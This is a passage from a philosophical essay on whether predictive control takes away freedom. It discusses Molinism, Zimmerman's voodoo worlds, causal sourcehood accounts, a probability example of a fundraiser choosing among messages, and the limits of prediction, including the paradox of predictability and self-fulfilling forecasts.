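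Bruce Langtry, whose work influenced Trakakis, describes a prison governor who can predict, five minutes ahead, when a prisoner will form the intention to leave. She normally keeps every door unlocked, but when she predicts an attempt, she starts a process that locks the doors four minutes later. All the prisoners want to leave, but for years none of them gets out. Langtry concludes that people can lack freedom because the system they live in guarantees that they will never do a certain thing.

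The governor's prisoners are not free to leave, because any prisoner who tries finds the door locked. Molina's God would leave the door open and put each prisoner in a situation in which the prisoner would freely decide to stay. In Langtry's case, as in Frankfurt's, a predictor stands ready to block any choice she does not want, so we cannot use it to judge a planner who has no need to block anything.

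### Control without limits

Dean Zimmerman strengthened the objection in *Yet Another Anti-Molinist Argument* (2009) by asking how far control of this kind could go. Molinists hold that the counterfactuals of freedom could have been different, that God does not choose them, and that ordinary facts about a person generally do not make the counterfactuals about him true. Zimmerman argues that Molinists therefore cannot rule out some very strange counterfactuals.

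Zimmerman's favourite example involves specks of dust that existed before the Big Bang and that God could have arranged in infinitely many patterns. Suppose a certain official would freely accept a bribe if the dust were in one pattern and freely refuse it if the dust were in another. God could then get either response by arranging dust billions of years before she was born. Now suppose that for every act open to every possible person, there is some dust pattern given which that person would freely perform it. In such a world, God could get anyone to do anything they were able to do, and they would do it freely, as Molinists understand freedom. Zimmerman calls these "voodoo worlds" and holds that people in them would be too easy to control to be free.

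He does not claim that the actual world is like this. Rubio classifies the argument as one from unacceptable possibilities, on which we should reject a theory if it implies that something is possible when it is not. A Molinist could try to escape by conceding that nobody in a voodoo world would be free. Had the counterfactuals turned out that way, God would have been unable to create free people, which would add to the limits he already faces. Zimmerman at first found this hard to accept. According to Bergmann, he later granted that Molinists might not mind such a limit, but still thought that their own views should keep them from making this concession.

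The argument depends on the judgement that people under such control are not free. Zimmerman reports that Molinists usually respond by insisting that a person can be under someone else's complete control and still be perfectly free. By complete control he means that the person cannot limit the controller's freedom to decide what that person will decide. In a passage that Bergmann quotes, Zimmerman says that he is tempted to reply that "being free analytically entails not being under the complete control of another". He means that the word "free" already excludes such control, as "bachelor" excludes having a wife. He admits, "I do not see how to prove this," so he tells stories in the hope that readers will come to share his judgement.

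### Taking away the dust

The voodoo worlds seem absurd partly because it is hard to believe that an arrangement of dust before the Big Bang could affect whether an official takes a bribe. That difficulty has nothing to do with control. The coloured paper in the earlier example was a poor reason for giving, but the donor saw it, whereas the official never sees the dust.

Bergmann therefore separates Zimmerman's argument into a complaint about irrelevance and a complaint about extreme control. To meet the first, he proposes that God cannot control what people freely do by changing anything irrelevant to their choices. On his proposal, a circumstance is relevant to a free choice only if it is part of the person's state of mind, conscious or not, or can affect it. The dust can't affect the official's mind, so God can't use it to steer her. The proposal may still let God steer her through what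 she remembers on the morning of the offer or how the briber speaks to her.

Zimmerman seems to think that Molinists are not entitled to this restriction. If nothing about a person's mind makes the counterfactuals about her true, it is unclear why only things that reach her mind should make a difference to them. Bergmann answers that what makes a circumstance relevant to a choice need not be what makes the counterfactual true. People choose in the light of their states of mind, so what cannot affect those states has no bearing on the choice, even if the counterfactual is true without anything making it true. His answer is consistent, but it leaves a coincidence that a critic might reasonably want explained. Nothing makes the counterfactuals true, yet they never vary with anything the person could not register.

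This dispute bears on whether Molinism is believable, but much less on premise 4, because the complaint about extreme control doesn't depend on irrelevant circumstances such as dust. Bergmann grants that someone could restate it using only relevant circumstances. Suppose a person would freely perform each act open to her given some memory, tone of voice or mood, and the planner can supply whichever is required. She then always responds to something she has in mind, as the donor does when he reads about last year's results, and the planner still has complete control.

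### The power to refuse

Thomas Flint, a leading defender of Molinism, replied in 2015 that Zimmerman had offered no argument that complete control excludes freedom, and had in effect admitted this. Flint thought that none of the stories should persuade a Molinist, or even a well-informed person who was undecided. Bergmann agrees.

Flint also gives a positive reason for thinking that the controlled person is free. Suppose that Bergmann would freely do a certain thing if he were in certain circumstances, and that he is in them and freely does it. Because he acts freely, he is able to refrain, and if he had refrained, the counterfactual would have been false. So although God has no power over which counterfactuals are true of Bergmann, Bergmann has some. Stefana has the same power once John has asked her, since she can still say no, but she lacks it if he never asks, because then she has no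 proposal to refuse. Zimmerman grants this power for the sake of argument and still thinks that the controlled person is unfree.

Hasker (1999), in *A new anti-Molinist argument*, argues that Molinists need people to bring about the truth of the counterfactuals about what they would do, and that people cannot do this because events already in the world's history entail those counterfactuals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler argument to the same effect. In its example, Stefana would accept if John proposed, and this would be true even if he never did, so her accepting does not make it true. If she cannot make the counterfactual true, she cannot make it false either, and so she cannot refuse.

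The last step of the simpler argument is doubtful. A vase may be fragile even if no one ever drops it, but if it survives a drop, it was not so fragile. Similarly, it may be true all along that Stefana would accept, but her refusal would show that it had never been true. Molinists differ on how much power this gives her. According to Bergmann, Merricks (2011) holds in *Truth and Molinism* that a person can make the counterfactual about him true just by acting as it describes. Bergmann himself claims only that the person can make it false by refraining.

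Even if Flint is right about the power, it does not help a person resist a planner. Suppose the official could refuse the bribe, and God wants her to accept. If she were going to refuse in this situation, God would have known and could have put her in a different one where she would accept. She can refuse on any particular occasion, but she can't surprise God, and in the extreme case she can't prevent him from having another way to get her to accept. It is unclear whether this takes away her freedom. Mill's honest man could not surprise his wife either, but she did not choose which wallets he found.

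Climenhaga and Rubio, in *Molinism*, try to supply the kind of argument that Flint found missing. They consider Eve, who sins when the serpent tempts her. If Molinism is true, they argue, some set of facts fully explains both her sin and everything she does that influences it, so she does not act freely. This is more than an appeal to intuition, although a Molinist may reply that Eve's act explains the counterfactual about what she would do, rather than the other way round.

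Their argument does not support premise 4 of the operator argument, however. That premise requires that someone else's use of the counterfactual take away freedom the person would otherwise have had. If prior facts fully explain what Eve does, she is unfree whether or not God uses them, and the planner affects her freedom no more than the predictor does in Kant's eclipse example. Hasker's argument does not support premise 4 for the same reason.

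### The man with the donkey

Both sides have used a story from the Gospel of Luke to test that claim. As Jesus approaches Jerusalem, he sends his disciples to fetch a donkey and tells them to say "The Lord has need of it" if anyone objects. They say it, and the owners let the donkey go. Jesus seems to have known that these words would be enough.

Some Christians regard this as a real case of God controlling a free act. Zimmerman accepts that the man with the donkey is free only if people in a voodoo world are free too. He expects his stories to convince readers that they are not, and concludes that the man was not free either. Bergmann accepts the same comparison, but it seems to him that the man gave up his donkey freely, so he concludes that people under extreme control are free as well.

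Bergmann adds that extreme control could hardly be worse for freedom than ordinary control. In the ordinary case, which every Molinist accepts, God controls all the free acts that actually happen. In the extreme case, he could also have brought about any act that might have happened but did not. It would be strange if a person could be free when God controls everything she actually does, but not when he could also have got her to do things she never does.

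The two arguments share a premise but run in opposite directions, so it matters which starting point deserves more trust. Bergmann's seems safer, because most people have lent something to someone they respected who needed it, while nobody has lived in a voodoo world. But the Gospel story may be appealing partly because of what it omits. Luke does not tell us that the man would have refused if the disciples had said something else. If he would have given the donkey to any follower of Jesus who asked politely, then Jesus predicted his response correctly, but Jesus's choice of words made no difference, and it is easy to think of the man as free. To test premise 4, we have to add that the man would have refused several other requests and that Jesus chose these words because they would work. Many people would still call him free, since he learned that the Lord needed his donkey and acted on it,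 but they would be judging a slightly different story.

Zimmerman's stories may also owe part of their appeal to something other than control. A person who could be brought to do anything, given the right mood or memory, has no commitments that hold in every situation. She would betray any friend in some mood. We may find it hard to think of her as free for that reason alone, even if there were no planner and her moods came by chance. Bergmann's ordinary case allows for people with firm commitments, which limit what God can get them to do, as the obstinacy of Hume's gaoler limited what the prisoner could get from him. So the extreme case might seem worse than the ordinary one even though the control over any single act is the same.

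### Whether the controller's goodness matters

Bergmann also objects to the word "manipulation" because it suggests bad motives, harm or disrespect. He sees no reason to assume any of these if God simply knows what people would freely do and plans accordingly. He thinks such control is good when God exercises it, because a perfect being would not abuse it and a creator has rights over his creatures that nobody else has. Parents sometimes rightly exercise a little of the same control over their children, but even well-meaning parents can take it too far.

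Bergmann makes a related point against open theists such as Zimmerman, who believe that God does not know in advance what free people will do. On their view, God still knows people's motives, weaknesses and histories far better than any confidence trickster knows his victims, and can arrange people's surroundings. Bergmann argues that a loving God would use this knowledge for people's good. If open theists accept that, they cannot object to Molina's God by saying that a good God would not steer people.

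These arguments address whether control is wrong, not whether the controlled person is free. If control by someone else takes away freedom, it does so even when the controller is perfectly good and has excellent reasons. If it does not, a swindler who knew what his victims would do in each situation would also leave them free, however badly he treated them. Bergmann's claim about freedom therefore applies to fundraisers too, although his assurances about God's character do not.

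The thesis *On Molinism and Manipulation* takes the opposite view of both questions, concluding that Molina's God would engage in objectionable manipulation and that any freedom people kept would be compatibilist, not the libertarian freedom Molinists promise. Molinists would reply that no prior cause determines these choices. But the charge is close to the truth in one respect, because Molinists deny that a choice is free if causes settle it, yet accept that it can be free when someone settles what it will be by choosing the situation.

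For the sake of argument, Zimmerman, Flint and Bergmann all allow that the planner knows what each person would do, that he chooses the circumstances for that reason, that nothing causes the person to choose as he does, and that the person is able to refuse. They disagree about whether being controlled by someone else is itself a loss of freedom, and better forecasts by the planner could not settle that. Two men might each give up a donkey on hearing the same words, in the same state of mind and with the same power to refuse. A planner chose the words for the first man because they would work, while a passer-by happened to say them to the second. Bergmann can say that the men are equally free, but Zimmerman has to say that the first lacks a freedom the second has, although their cases differ only in how someone else came to choose the words.

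## Causal tests for when prediction becomes control

The planner and the passer-by said the same words to two men in the same state of mind. But if the men had been about to refuse, the planner would have chosen other words, whereas the passer-by would have walked on. Some philosophers have tried to build a test of control on differences of this kind, using a theory of causation that computer scientists and psychologists also use.

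### Causes as things someone could change

Interventionism holds, roughly, that X causes Y if changing X would change Y. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing its needle down with a finger brings no rain, so the needle does not cause the storm. The change has to affect X alone. Lowering the air pressure would alter both the needle and the weather, so it would not show whether one affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the commonsense idea that people could exploit causal relationships "for purposes of manipulation and control".

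The theory suits influencers, because they forecast what a person would do if such changes were made. But under this theory, many things count as causes. If the donor had decided not to give, there would have been no gift, so his decision caused it. In the four cases in ten where only the better letter works, sending the other letter would also have meant no gift, so the fundraiser's choice of letter caused it too. To say that she was in control and he was not, we need a way to rank causes.

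### Finding the source among the causes

Deery and Nahmias proposed such a ranking in 2017 to defend compatibilism against an argument based on Mele's story of the goddess Diana, who designs a man to steal. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, present the argument with two men. Danny, who lives in a deterministic world and has ordinary parents, finds a wallet containing $500 and its owner's ID. He deliberates and keeps the money. Manny's life follows exactly the same course, but Diana designed his zygote so that it would. Defenders of the argument expect us to judge that Manny is not free. They add that no relevant difference separates him from Danny, and conclude that neither Danny nor anyone else in a deterministic world is free.

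The reply is that the theft has its source in Danny in one case and in Diana in the other. The source of an event, on this account, is the cause with the strongest link to it, and Tierney and Glick distinguish two kinds of strength, reliability and stability. A link is more reliable if it predicts the outcome under a wider range of changes to the cause while the circumstances stay fixed. It is more stable if it holds under a wider range of changes to the circumstances. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, but only up to a certain length, which limits the reliability of the link between stretch and pull. If the rule also failed in cold weather, that would limit the link's stability.

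Danny's decision would still lead to the theft if it were raining, or if the wallet were brown instead of black, but not if a police officer suddenly appeared. The same is true of Manny's decision, taken by itself. Diana's decision would lead to the theft in a wider range of circumstances, because she wants it to happen and has planned for whatever might prevent it. In *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, Torek recounts an example from the 2017 paper in which the man's sister calls with exciting news just as he comes upon the wallet. Danny would take the call and forget the money. Diana would have foreseen the call and made sure Manny had turned off his phone earlier in the day.

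William James described the same feature of purposeful action in 1890. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and if a card blocks the way they press uselessly against it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet, but if a wall blocks his way he climbs it. He varies his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether they reach the magnet depends on luck.

The philosopher Marius Usher objects that Diana acts only once, thirty years before the theft, so she can do nothing if it rains on the day. Tierney and Glick answer that if it had been going to rain, she would have known and designed Manny differently. This answer works for a goddess with that foresight, but a fundraiser who cannot foresee that the donor's boiler will burst has to be able to respond after it does.

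### A friend, a charity with one letter and a fundraiser who adapts

Suppose a friend bets that a donor will give this December. If we changed the bet and nothing else, the donor would still give. The friend's forecast therefore does not cause the gift, however accurate it is, just as a barometer's needle does not cause the weather.

A charity might send everyone on its list the same letter every December. The letter causes a donor's gift if he would not have given without it. But if his boiler bursts, or he reads that the charity's director has bought a yacht, he won't give, and the charity will do nothing about it. Once he has decided to give, though, he will find another way if something stops him, such as paying online during a postal strike. He is the source of the gift because he adjusts what he does to make sure it happens.

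This remains true even if the letter has brought a gift 99 times out of 100. A success rate records how the letter did in the circumstances that arose, but stability also depends on how it would do in others. If the donor's income has never fallen, the record does not show what he would do if it fell.

The final case is a fundraiser who wants this particular gift and has many ways of getting it. She knows when he is paid, which of his old teachers he admires and which stories move him. If his boiler bursts, she waits for his bonus. If he loses enthusiasm for the charity, she has the teacher write to him. She finds ways around his reluctance as Romeo finds ways around the wall, so changes that would make the single letter fail do not stop her, and neither do some that would make him abandon a decision of his own.

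Only the fundraiser who adapts much resembles an operator. The friend may forecast just as accurately, but he has no aim that the forecast serves. The charity has an aim but no alternative if its first attempt fails. The fundraiser with the 60% and 99% wordings is closer to the charity, since she makes one well-informed choice and accepts the rare refusal. According to Tierney and Glick, Deery and Nahmias would accept that Manny can be responsible for the theft if Diana could not ensure it. By the same reasoning, a human influencer whose success depends on circumstances she can neither foresee nor correct leaves the target as the source of his choice.

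A stable link between an influence and a response does not always show that the influencer is in control. If a stranger shouts that a man's daughter is drowning, the man will jump into the river whatever the weather, his clothes, or the stranger's accent. Hardly anything could break the link between the shout and the jump because the father loves his daughter, and the stranger has adjusted nothing to keep it stable. Before we call the influencer an operator, we need to know that her adjustments, rather than the target's commitments, maintain the link.

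### Dennett on causes that want nothing

In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett distinguishes being caused from being controlled. He defines control as a relation in which A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. A controller therefore has to want something. The distant past may have caused everything a person does, but it had no wishes about that person and does not try again when they resist. Dennett thinks much of the fear of determinism comes from imagining such causes as hidden agents with plans for us.

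By his definition, the charity has little control over the donor. It can prevent a donation by not writing to the donor, but it cannot ensure one. The adapting fundraiser can ensure either outcome.

In the lecture that contrasts remote control with ballistic flight, Dennett (2019) describes a thought experiment he is developing with the philosopher Keith Frankish. They imagine moving all of a drone pilot's controls on board, step by step, until no other agent controls the drone. Its movements would still have causes, but nobody else would be steering it. On this view, the donor has reason to fear control by another person who has aims and receives feedback, but not control by physics.

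According to the lecture, a person who does not want to become someone's puppet also needs to keep his thinking private. Dennett believes many people have inflated this reasonable wish for privacy into a desire to be absolutely unpredictable, but simple arithmetic shows that they need much less.

### Ten messages: an illustration

In a hypothetical example, an influencer has ten messages and can send one. The target would accept each message with probability 0.3, independently of the others.

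If she picks a message blindly, she succeeds 30% of the time. If she can foresee perfectly how he would respond to each message, she fails only when he would refuse all ten. He would refuse any one with probability 0.7, so her chance of success is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97.

The target is no more gullible than before. He would still refuse seven messages in ten, but the influencer no longer sends him those.

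Real forecasts are fallible. Suppose she flags 90% of the messages that would work and 10% of those that would fail, then sends one of the flagged messages at random. The chance that a given message would work and be flagged is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that it would fail and be flagged is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. So 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, of her flagged messages would work. Occasionally she flags none of the ten and has to guess, which lowers her overall success rate to about 78%.

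A larger stock of messages would hardly help her, because about a fifth of the messages she flags would still fail. Her success depends more on how accurate her forecasts are. If she flagged only 70% of the working messages and 30% of the failing ones, she would succeed about half the time. So a target who keeps some of his thinking private can protect himself considerably while remaining fairly predictable.

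The example also shows what stability means. If bad news about the charity halved the target's willingness, so that he would accept each message with probability 0.15, the success rate of a blindly chosen message would also halve, from 30% to 15%. The perfect predictor's would fall only from 97% to about 80%, because she could switch to whichever message still worked.

Without any forecasts, she could also succeed 97% of the time by sending the messages one after another until he agreed, provided that refusing one did not make him less likely to agree to a later one. But on average he would refuse more than twice, and he would notice, which might give him a reason to refuse for good. With perfect prediction, she sends a single message, and he cannot tell from it that she passed over others.

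### What the target still controls

The target in the example decides which messages work. The influencer discovers his responses rather than creating them, much as Molina's God discovers what free people would do. About three times in a hundred, no message works.

His general reluctance is a weak defence, however, against someone who can choose among many approaches. To bring a perfect predictor with ten messages back down to a 30% success rate, he would have to accept only about one message in 28.

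A firm commitment protects him better because it makes his responses correlated. Suppose that on half of all occasions he has already promised his spare money elsewhere and would refuse any message, and on the other half he would accept each message with probability 0.6. He still accepts 30% of messages overall, but the perfect predictor now succeeds only half the time. The 97% figure assumes that his responses are independent. Real people's refusals often share a reason, so assuming independence overstates the influencer's success with them, and experiments in steering choices are needed to measure by how much.

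A person may also control whether messages persuade him for good reasons. Suppose he would accept any one message for a worthy cause with probability 0.3 and any one for an unworthy cause with probability 0.03. If each cause picks a message blindly, he is ten times as likely to support the worthy one. If each cause instead has a perfect predictor and ten messages to choose from, with his response to each independent of the others, the worthy cause succeeds 97% of the time and the unworthy one about 26% of the time, so he is less than four times as likely to support the worthy one. He still judges each message himself, but the unworthy cause can now select the messages he would misjudge, so his choices overall become a poorer guide to what deserves support.

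The target can still respond to reasons, since he would refuse nearly all the messages for the unworthy cause. But the influencer has arranged for him to use that ability mostly in cases where it fails. It is clearer that this makes a particular choice worse than that it makes the choice unfree.

### When reliability and stability disagree

The strongest criticism of the sourcehood account is that its two measures can identify different people as the source. Tierney and Glick imagine a mafia boss who hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin decides to poison the man's dinner on a Thursday evening, and does so.

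The assassin's decision has a more reliable link to the murder than the boss's. She can choose the means and the time, and each choice predicts a particular kind of killing, whereas the boss can choose only whether to hire someone and whom to hire. But the boss's decision has a more stable link to the murder. An assassin killing for fun or practice might stay at home if it rained or she caught a cold. One hired by the boss will probably go ahead, and if she fails, he can hire another.

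If the source must score higher on both measures, the murder has no source and neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible for it, which is absurd. If scoring higher on either measure is enough, both are sources, which sounds right. But Manny's decision is as reliably linked to the theft as Diana's, so he is also a source, and the account no longer distinguishes him from Danny.

Giving priority to either reliability or stability does not help much. If reliability comes first, the boss is not responsible because he had fewer options than the assassin. If stability comes first, the assassin is not responsible, and neither is a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole. The pothole might have led to a crash under a wider range of conditions than his distraction did, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

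The most promising repair is to let sourcehood come in degrees. The boss and the assassin can then both be sources, perhaps with the boss ahead. But Manny's link to his theft is exactly as strong as Danny's, so he is as much a source as Danny, even though Diana is a stronger source than he is. If the shares had to add up to one, Diana's share would reduce Manny's, but Tierney and Glick cite experiments in which ordinary people do not divide responsibility that way. Torek makes a similar point against the original account. He thinks that when several people pursue a goal together, responsibility usually multiplies instead of going to only one of them.

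A defender could reply that the boss's order belongs among the assassin's own reasons, which would make her decision at least as stable as the boss's. But then she alone would be the source, and the boss would again not count as one. Tierney and Glick also find it suspicious to use views about responsibility to draw a causal diagram meant to determine who is responsible.

They conclude that the account is good at finding the best place to intervene, which need not be a person who deserves blame. Filling in the pothole may be the best way to prevent crashes even though the driver was at fault. Similarly, restricting the adapting fundraiser might be the best way to reduce the number of donors who make gifts they later regret, but it would not follow that any of those gifts was unfree.

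Like the bribed gaoler, the assassin counts against premise 4 of the operator argument, since nearly everyone would hold her responsible even though the boss could try again with someone else. Someone who accepts the argument might answer that the assassin knew what the boss wanted when she took his money, while the donor does not know that the fundraiser chose his letter from many. That distinction is fair, but it concerns what the target knows, which neither reliability nor stability measures.

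### A path fixed in advance

To distinguish Diana's man from an ordinary one, Torek asks whether each man's past is independent of him. People assume that the past is independent of what they do now. Torek accepts this for large-scale facts but argues that it does not hold for microscopic detail if our best deterministic physics is right.

He argues, roughly, that tiny differences can grow into large ones, as they do in the weather, so tracing a theft back to causes that guaranteed it thirty years earlier requires describing the world particle by particle. At that level the laws work equally well in both directions in time, and the present state fixes the past states just as the past fixes the present. If the man had returned the wallet, then, the microscopic state of the world thirty years ago would have been different too. The man does not cause that earlier state, but it is not an obstacle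 that exists regardless of what he does.

Torek describes a woman, Alice, who leaves for work at eight o'clock and stirs the air by her front door. Two weeks later, a certain snowflake blows off an Antarctic ice shelf. Had she left a second earlier or later, a different snowflake would have blown away. The laws of nature connect her leaving at eight to a distant event she has no control over, but nobody would infer that she has no control over when she leaves. Torek thinks that, likewise, tracing an action back to the distant past does not show that the person had no control over it.

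Diana is different because nothing the man does affects her. If his reasoning had been leading him to return the wallet, she would have used some other motive to make him steal it. Torek says that she usurps the control he would otherwise have had. This kind of manipulation fixes the course of a person's life in a way that determinism does not.

Mele's defenders might make Diana a physical being, subject to the same two-way laws. Torek replies that she would then have to contain all the information that shapes the man's life, even if we ignore the limit that the speed of light puts on what she could find out. If her hold on that information is too rigid to count as knowledge, she does not control him. If it does count as knowledge, his thinking becomes part of hers, like one region of a larger brain, and he is no longer a separate person whom she could control.

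The argument relies on physics that may not describe our world, and Torek does not claim to settle whether Diana's man is free. But one part of it applies to fundraisers regardless of the physics. Diana's control is special because she would get her result however the man's deliberation went. The same is true, to a degree, of the influencer with ten messages. Typically three of the ten would work, so if the target had judged one of those differently, she would have sent one of the other two. Exactly one message works only about 12% of the time, and then his judgement of that message decides whether she succeeds.

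This kind of independence doesn't by itself show that he is unfree. If three of the ten messages each report a fact about the charity's work that would persuade him, he has several good reasons to give, and there is nothing wrong with one persuading him if another fails. But the link between her and his gift would be just as stable if the messages differed only in the colour of the paper, so its stability doesn't show whether he is responding to good reasons.

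On rival "bypassing" views, manipulation threatens freedom when it gets round a person's capacity to weigh reasons. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares these views with accounts that locate the difference in the manipulator, and mentions a familiar problem for such accounts, the case where a natural force replaces the manipulator. Suppose no fundraiser chose the coloured paper and the printer simply ran out of white. On an account that considers only whether an agent is in control, the donor's gift is now free, though he responded to the same colour in the same way. A bypassing view implies the same verdict in both cases, and a different one for the donor who read about the charity's work.

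## Proofs about the limits of predicting a choice

The first premise of the operator argument is that the influencer knows what the target would do under each approach. Molina's God has this knowledge by definition, and so does the influencer who can foresee the answer to each of her ten messages. Physics and logic both limit how much of this knowledge anyone living in the world could have.

### Influences still on their way

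Deery and Nahmias argue that nobody inside a universe like ours could foretell everything, even if determinism is true. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse it all. Philosophers have often assumed since then that determinism would allow someone, in principle, to foretell everything.

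They imagine someone who lines up 5,000 dominoes so that the last will fall 500 seconds after the first and switch on a "Happy New Year" sign. She topples the first one 500 seconds before midnight. At that moment a flare leaves the sun. Its radiation reaches Earth 500 seconds later and disables the switch, so the sign stays dark. Even if she knew everything about the dominoes, the wiring and the laws of physics, she could not have known about the flare before its radiation arrived, because no news of it could reach her faster than light.

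An event's backward light cone is the set of past events that could have influenced it. The flare is inside the backward light cone of what happens at the sign at midnight, but outside that of the first domino's fall. To be certain about midnight, the predictor would need information from the whole of midnight's cone, but she can have it only from the domino's smaller one. Deery and Nahmias call this the light-cone limit. It is a serious problem for Diana, who plans a theft thirty years ahead. Suppose that as she assembles the zygote, a civilisation thirty light-years away sends Earth a message. It arrives just before the man would have found the wallet, and he stays at home to watch the news.

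Prediction is no easier in Newtonian physics, which sets no limit on how fast an influence can travel. Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that a predictor who has listed any number of past events can still be wrong if she has left out the pull of one more body. She would also have to know that her list was complete, and she could collect facts forever without learning that.

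Defenders of the Diana story could place her outside the universe, like Molina's God. Deery and Nahmias reply that the story would then be about a creator rather than determinism, and that it would need an explanation of how a being outside nature acts on a zygote.

The light-cone limit only rules out certainty, which the fundraiser never had. If she expects an answer within a week, the events she cannot possibly know about when she posts the letter are those too far away for their light to have reached her. Some of them could affect the answer. A solar flare in 1989 cut off electricity to six million people in Québec for nine hours, and a donor without power may not get round to giving. But such events are rare, and she can allow for them by being slightly less confident. When she is wrong about one request in a hundred, the reason is far more likely to be something like the donor's boiler,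 which someone could have told her about. Better information could therefore bring her accuracy closer to 100% without breaking any law of physics.

Deery and Nahmias accept this. They say that Diana might succeed with some predictions about the near future, because Earth is a relatively closed system, and that ordinary people can be fairly confident about events they control in real time by adjusting what they do. So the limit is a bigger problem for a designer who acts once and waits thirty years than for a caller who can hear the donor hesitate and adjust.

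These limits may not matter to someone worried about determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, people are alarmed by the idea that physical necessity ties their every move to the distant past, like a marionette's strings, whether or not any demon can predict what they will do. The operator argument, by contrast, requires a predictor who exists and uses her forecasts. Limits on real predictors therefore matter to that argument, but this one still allows 99% accuracy.

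### Telling someone what he will do

Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red when given the prediction that it will flash green, and green when given the prediction that it will flash red. Anyone who can write a simple computer program could build one, and it could work in a deterministic world. Yet no predictor who has to tell the box her prediction can get it right.

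A person can behave in the same way. If a donor has resolved to defy any forecast he hears, he will refuse when the fundraiser announces that he will give, and give when she announces that he will refuse, so any yes-or-no forecast she announces will be false. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Karl Popper made a similar point about classical physics in 1950, and Donald MacKay discussed the paradox in connection with free choice in 1960. Michael Scriven's 1965 paper on it drew replies from Alvin Goldman, David Lewis and others.

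More knowledge would not help the fundraiser. What the donor does depends on what she announces, so she has to know her own announcement before she can work out the right one. If she plans to announce that he will give, she can calculate that he will refuse, and if she changes the announcement to say he will refuse, she can calculate that he will give. In a version Scriven considered, she announces nothing, but the donor has the same information and works out her forecast for himself, so it matters who can calculate faster.

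The paradox arises only if the fundraiser tells the donor her prediction. A bystander who hears the announcement can easily predict the donor's answer, and so can the fundraiser if she keeps her prediction to herself. The computer scientist Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, therefore gives the paradox little weight. Alice can seal her forecast of Bob's choice in an envelope and let him open it after he has chosen. If she could do this reliably, Aaronson thinks, Bob's idea of himself would probably change as much as if he had heard the forecasts beforehand. He also thinks limits on computing would do little to stop Alice from predicting Bob, because she needs only slightly more computing power than he has.

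The paradox also doesn't prevent the fundraiser from making accurate conditional forecasts. She may know that the defiant donor would give if she said nothing, refuse if she told him that he would give, and give if she told him that he would refuse. All three forecasts can be correct, although neither announcement would come true. She can even get the gift by telling him that he is sure to refuse, so his consistent defiance makes him as easy to steer as someone who always obeys.

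### Announced forecasts that come true

An announced prediction can more easily stay accurate if it is a probability rather than a yes or a no. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people react to the forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes two replies from 1954. Herbert Simon studied elections in which voters shift toward the predicted winner or the predicted loser, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the price of a commodity. Both papers showed that a forecast can, in principle, still be accurate after people react to it.

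On a graph with the announced percentage along the bottom and the percentage of people who then comply up the side, the forecast is correct wherever the line showing people's reactions meets the diagonal from 0% to 100%. The line starts on or above the diagonal, because at least 0% will comply if the forecaster announces 0%, and ends on or below it, because at most 100% will comply if she announces 100%. If the line has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, at what mathematicians call a fixed point. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani relied on a more general theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, which also applies to forecasts of many quantities at once.

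Suppose that 90% of a charity's regular donors would give if they heard no forecast. If the charity announces that a fraction *p* will give, some of them resent being taken for granted, and the fraction who give becomes

0.9 − 0.6*p*.

If the charity announces 90%, only 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36, or 36%, will give. The forecast was correct until the charity published it. To find a forecast that stays correct after publication, the charity has to solve *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625, or 56.25%.

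The charity could approach this figure without knowing the formula by publishing each year's result as the next year's forecast. After announcing 90% and getting 36%, it would announce 36% and get 68.4%, then announce 68.4% and get about 49%. Each result would be closer to 56.25% than the one before. But if an extra percentage point in the forecast put off more than one donor in a hundred, the results would swing further from the fixed point each year, even though a fixed point would still exist.

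The paradox remains when reactions change abruptly, because there may then be no fixed point. Suppose a donor gives whenever the announced probability of his giving is below 50%, and refuses otherwise. Any forecast below 50% makes him certain to give, and any other makes him certain to refuse, so no announced probability is correct. The 1954 proofs don't apply to him because they assume that reactions change without jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that even with jumps, a forecaster can match what people do on average by choosing at random among several forecasts, and can learn how to do so by watching how people react. With this donor, she could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 49% or 51%. He would give every time he heard 49% and refuse every time he heard 51%, so he would give half the time, and her forecasts would average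 50%. But they would be no closer to what he did on each occasion than a constant forecast of 50%. Perdomo proves that forecasts can match what people do on average while explaining none of the variation in it.

Finding the fixed point can also be hard in practice. Palacio-Vera (2023) argues in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know how people will react, including how far they will believe her, so she might never find a correct public forecast even if one exists. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a more general model of markets, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

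There may also be more than one fixed point. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. In a bank run everyone is a tracker, because each customer withdraws her money if she expects the others to withdraw theirs. Suppose a charity's donors are all trackers who give only if they expect more than half of the others to give, and who believe whatever the charity announces. If it announces that all of them will give, they will, and if it announces that none will, none will. Both forecasts remain true when published, so the charity can steer its donors by choosing which one to publish.

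### Disclosure as a test of freedom

Some forecasts are reliable only while the target doesn't know about them, so one possible test of whether a choice is free is disclosure. On this test, the donor chose freely if he would still have given after the fundraiser told him what she foresaw, and she was controlling him if he wouldn't have. Ismael's view lends this some support. She argues that the ability to defy any forecast revealed to us is a better candidate than most for what our freedom consists in, and that we would have this ability even in a deterministic world. She compares a person's decision to a prediction that makes itself true, because whatever he decides to do is what he will have decided to do.

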